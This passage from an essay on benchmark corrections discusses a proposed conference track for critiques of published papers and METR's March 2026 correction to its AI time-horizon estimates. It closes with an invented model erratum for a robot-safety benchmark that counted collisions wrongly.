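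One proposal is for the main conferences to create a peer-reviewed track for critiques of published papers, probably starting with a pilot. Reviewers would judge whether a critique is rigorous, constructive and important enough to change what people believe. The original authors would have a role in the review, and the conference would link each accepted critique to the paper it concerns. The track would also cover critiques of reproducible results that do not support the conclusions drawn from them.

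One objection to a separate track for refutations is that conferences already accept strong ones, and some have won awards. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that many reviewers do not care about the earlier paper, while a few have ties to it. Another objection is that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions, which they hope to prevent with strict criteria and a right of reply. They acknowledge that a refutation can itself be wrong, citing the first attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere. To guard against this, they propose strict review standards, a role for the original authors, and possibly several rounds of discussion between authors and reviewers.

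The proposed track could also add to the existing bias towards publishing reversals. A study that repairs a benchmark and finds the old ranking unchanged is not a refutation, and it would have difficulty meeting a test based on how much it changes people's beliefs. The link to the original paper may be the most useful part of the proposal, and a conference could add such links without creating a track.

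NeurIPS accepted Schaeffer and colleagues' paper for its 2025 position-paper track, but no conference appears to have adopted the paper's proposal. The closest step is a trial at NeurIPS in December 2026, when the long-running Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge becomes an official track, according to the conference's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*.

This track is open to confirmations as well as failures, which avoids the bias towards reversals. However, a study must first pass review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and it will not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings. It must also concern papers from 2025 or later, so a re-run of the 2019 Safety Gym experiments would not qualify. The call does not provide for a notice on the original paper.

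### METR's corrected time horizons

Organisations that publish results on their own websites can correct them much faster. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which the model succeeds half the time. Time horizon measures capability, but METR prioritises tests that help assess the risks of AI systems acting on their own.

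In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) gives the formula for a model's chance of success:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and β that best fit the model's results on about 230 tasks.

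Until 3 March 2026, METR's code penalised large values of β, the steepness of the curve relating a model's success rate to task length. This made every curve too shallow. Strong models succeed on most of the tasks, and a shallower curve falls to 50 per cent at a longer task length, so the code set their time horizons (*h*) too high. It tended to set *h* too low for weak models.

The mistake also lowered the 80 per cent horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five. This horizon equals *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). With *h* at 12 hours, it is about 1 hour 11 minutes when β is 0.6 and 45 minutes when β is 0.5 (these values of β are invented).

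The correction reduced the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 now has a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, so its earlier figure was at most about 15 hours. METR published that figure on 20 February, 11 days before the correction.

METR first reported the error in one line of the update log for *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The line mentioned a "regularization mistake" but gave no old or new values. The full explanation, with a chart of the old and new estimates, followed on 20 March.

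The error was smaller than the uncertainty METR already reported, which is often a factor of two in either direction. Leaving out the public tasks would have reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 40 per cent, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The error invalidated any claim that relied on the exact number of hours, but Opus 4.6 still had the longest horizon of any model METR had measured by 20 March.

Such claims spread. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, an essay by a METR researcher, uses the figure of about 12 hours to revise a forecast for the end of 2026, though it warns readers not to take the number literally.

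METR had handled an earlier change differently. On 29 January 2026 it introduced Time Horizon 1.1, which used more tasks and new testing software. METR reported that the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11 per cent. It gave the new series its own version number and kept the old series on its website.

The March correction did not get a new version number. A citation of "Time Horizon 1.1" for Opus 4.6 could therefore refer to the original or the corrected value, and readers could tell which only if they knew when the paper's authors looked it up. Under the rule that any change capable of altering a score needs a new version, the corrected series should have been 1.2.

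### Which practices have evidence behind them

Saving model outputs is the practice with the best evidence of benefit. Re-scoring saved outputs revealed changes in HELM's toxicity ranking and in 611 HealthCraft verdicts, and reading them revealed Pythia's empty answers. Keeping old versions runnable has also helped. McLean and colleagues needed Meta-World's old rewards to measure the effect of the new ones.

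The evidence for sharing code is weaker, because Gundersen and colleagues compared only 22 papers, and because researchers who share code may also be more careful in other ways.

Nobody appears to have measured whether new version numbers prevent bad comparisons. The Meta-World case shows that a missing version number can cause harm, but readers may overlook a number just as they overlooked PaCo's footnote. Researchers could test this by counting the papers that compare new AntMaze version 4 scores with scores copied from earlier versions. The refutations track and standard errata are still untested proposals.

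### A model erratum

An erratum can still be worth writing, because it takes little effort and saves readers from having to work out the information themselves. The invented example below returns to Alder and Birch, the two methods for training delivery robots, and the fault that counted a robot's first touch of the floor as four collisions.

Suppose the original paper claimed that Alder causes fewer collisions than Birch, that Birch exceeds the limit of 25, and that staying within the limit reduces Alder's reward by 30 per cent.

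| Part of the erratum | Entry |
|---|---|
| Affected versions | Benchmark versions 1.2 to 1.4, with every engine version. Version 1.5 contains the fix. |
| Direction of error | Every episode's cost is 4 too high, so both methods look less safe than they are. |
| Corrected values | Alder 18 (was 22), Birch 23 (was 27) |
| Claim withdrawn | Birch breaks the limit of 25. |
| Claim retained | Alder causes fewer collisions than Birch. |
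| Claim unresolved | Staying within the limit costs Alder 30 per cent of its reward. |
| Re-run status, 12 March | Saved trajectories re-scored. Retraining on version 1.5 not started. |

The third claim is unresolved because the robots learned from the faulty cost. A target of 25 for the measured cost was really a target of 21, so Alder may have made its robots more cautious than the limit required and given up more reward than necessary. Re-scoring corrects the collision counts of the existing robots, but only retraining can show what Alder's robots would have learned from the correct cost. For the same reason, the first two claims apply only to the existing robots until someone retrains robots with both methods.

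The direction of the error matters most to people who have reused the numbers. If another team tested a new method on version 1.5 and copied Birch's old score of 27 as the baseline, their method would appear to prevent four more collisions per episode than it does. With the erratum, they can correct the comparison without running any experiments.

The notice should appear on the paper's page and in the benchmark's changelog, since people may look in only one. It should also leave the old values visible. In Batzner and colleagues' collection, nobody can edit a record after it is accepted, and corrections and retractions are separate entries, so a reader who finds the old number elsewhere can still trace it. The date on the re-run status lets readers notice if the promised retraining never happens.
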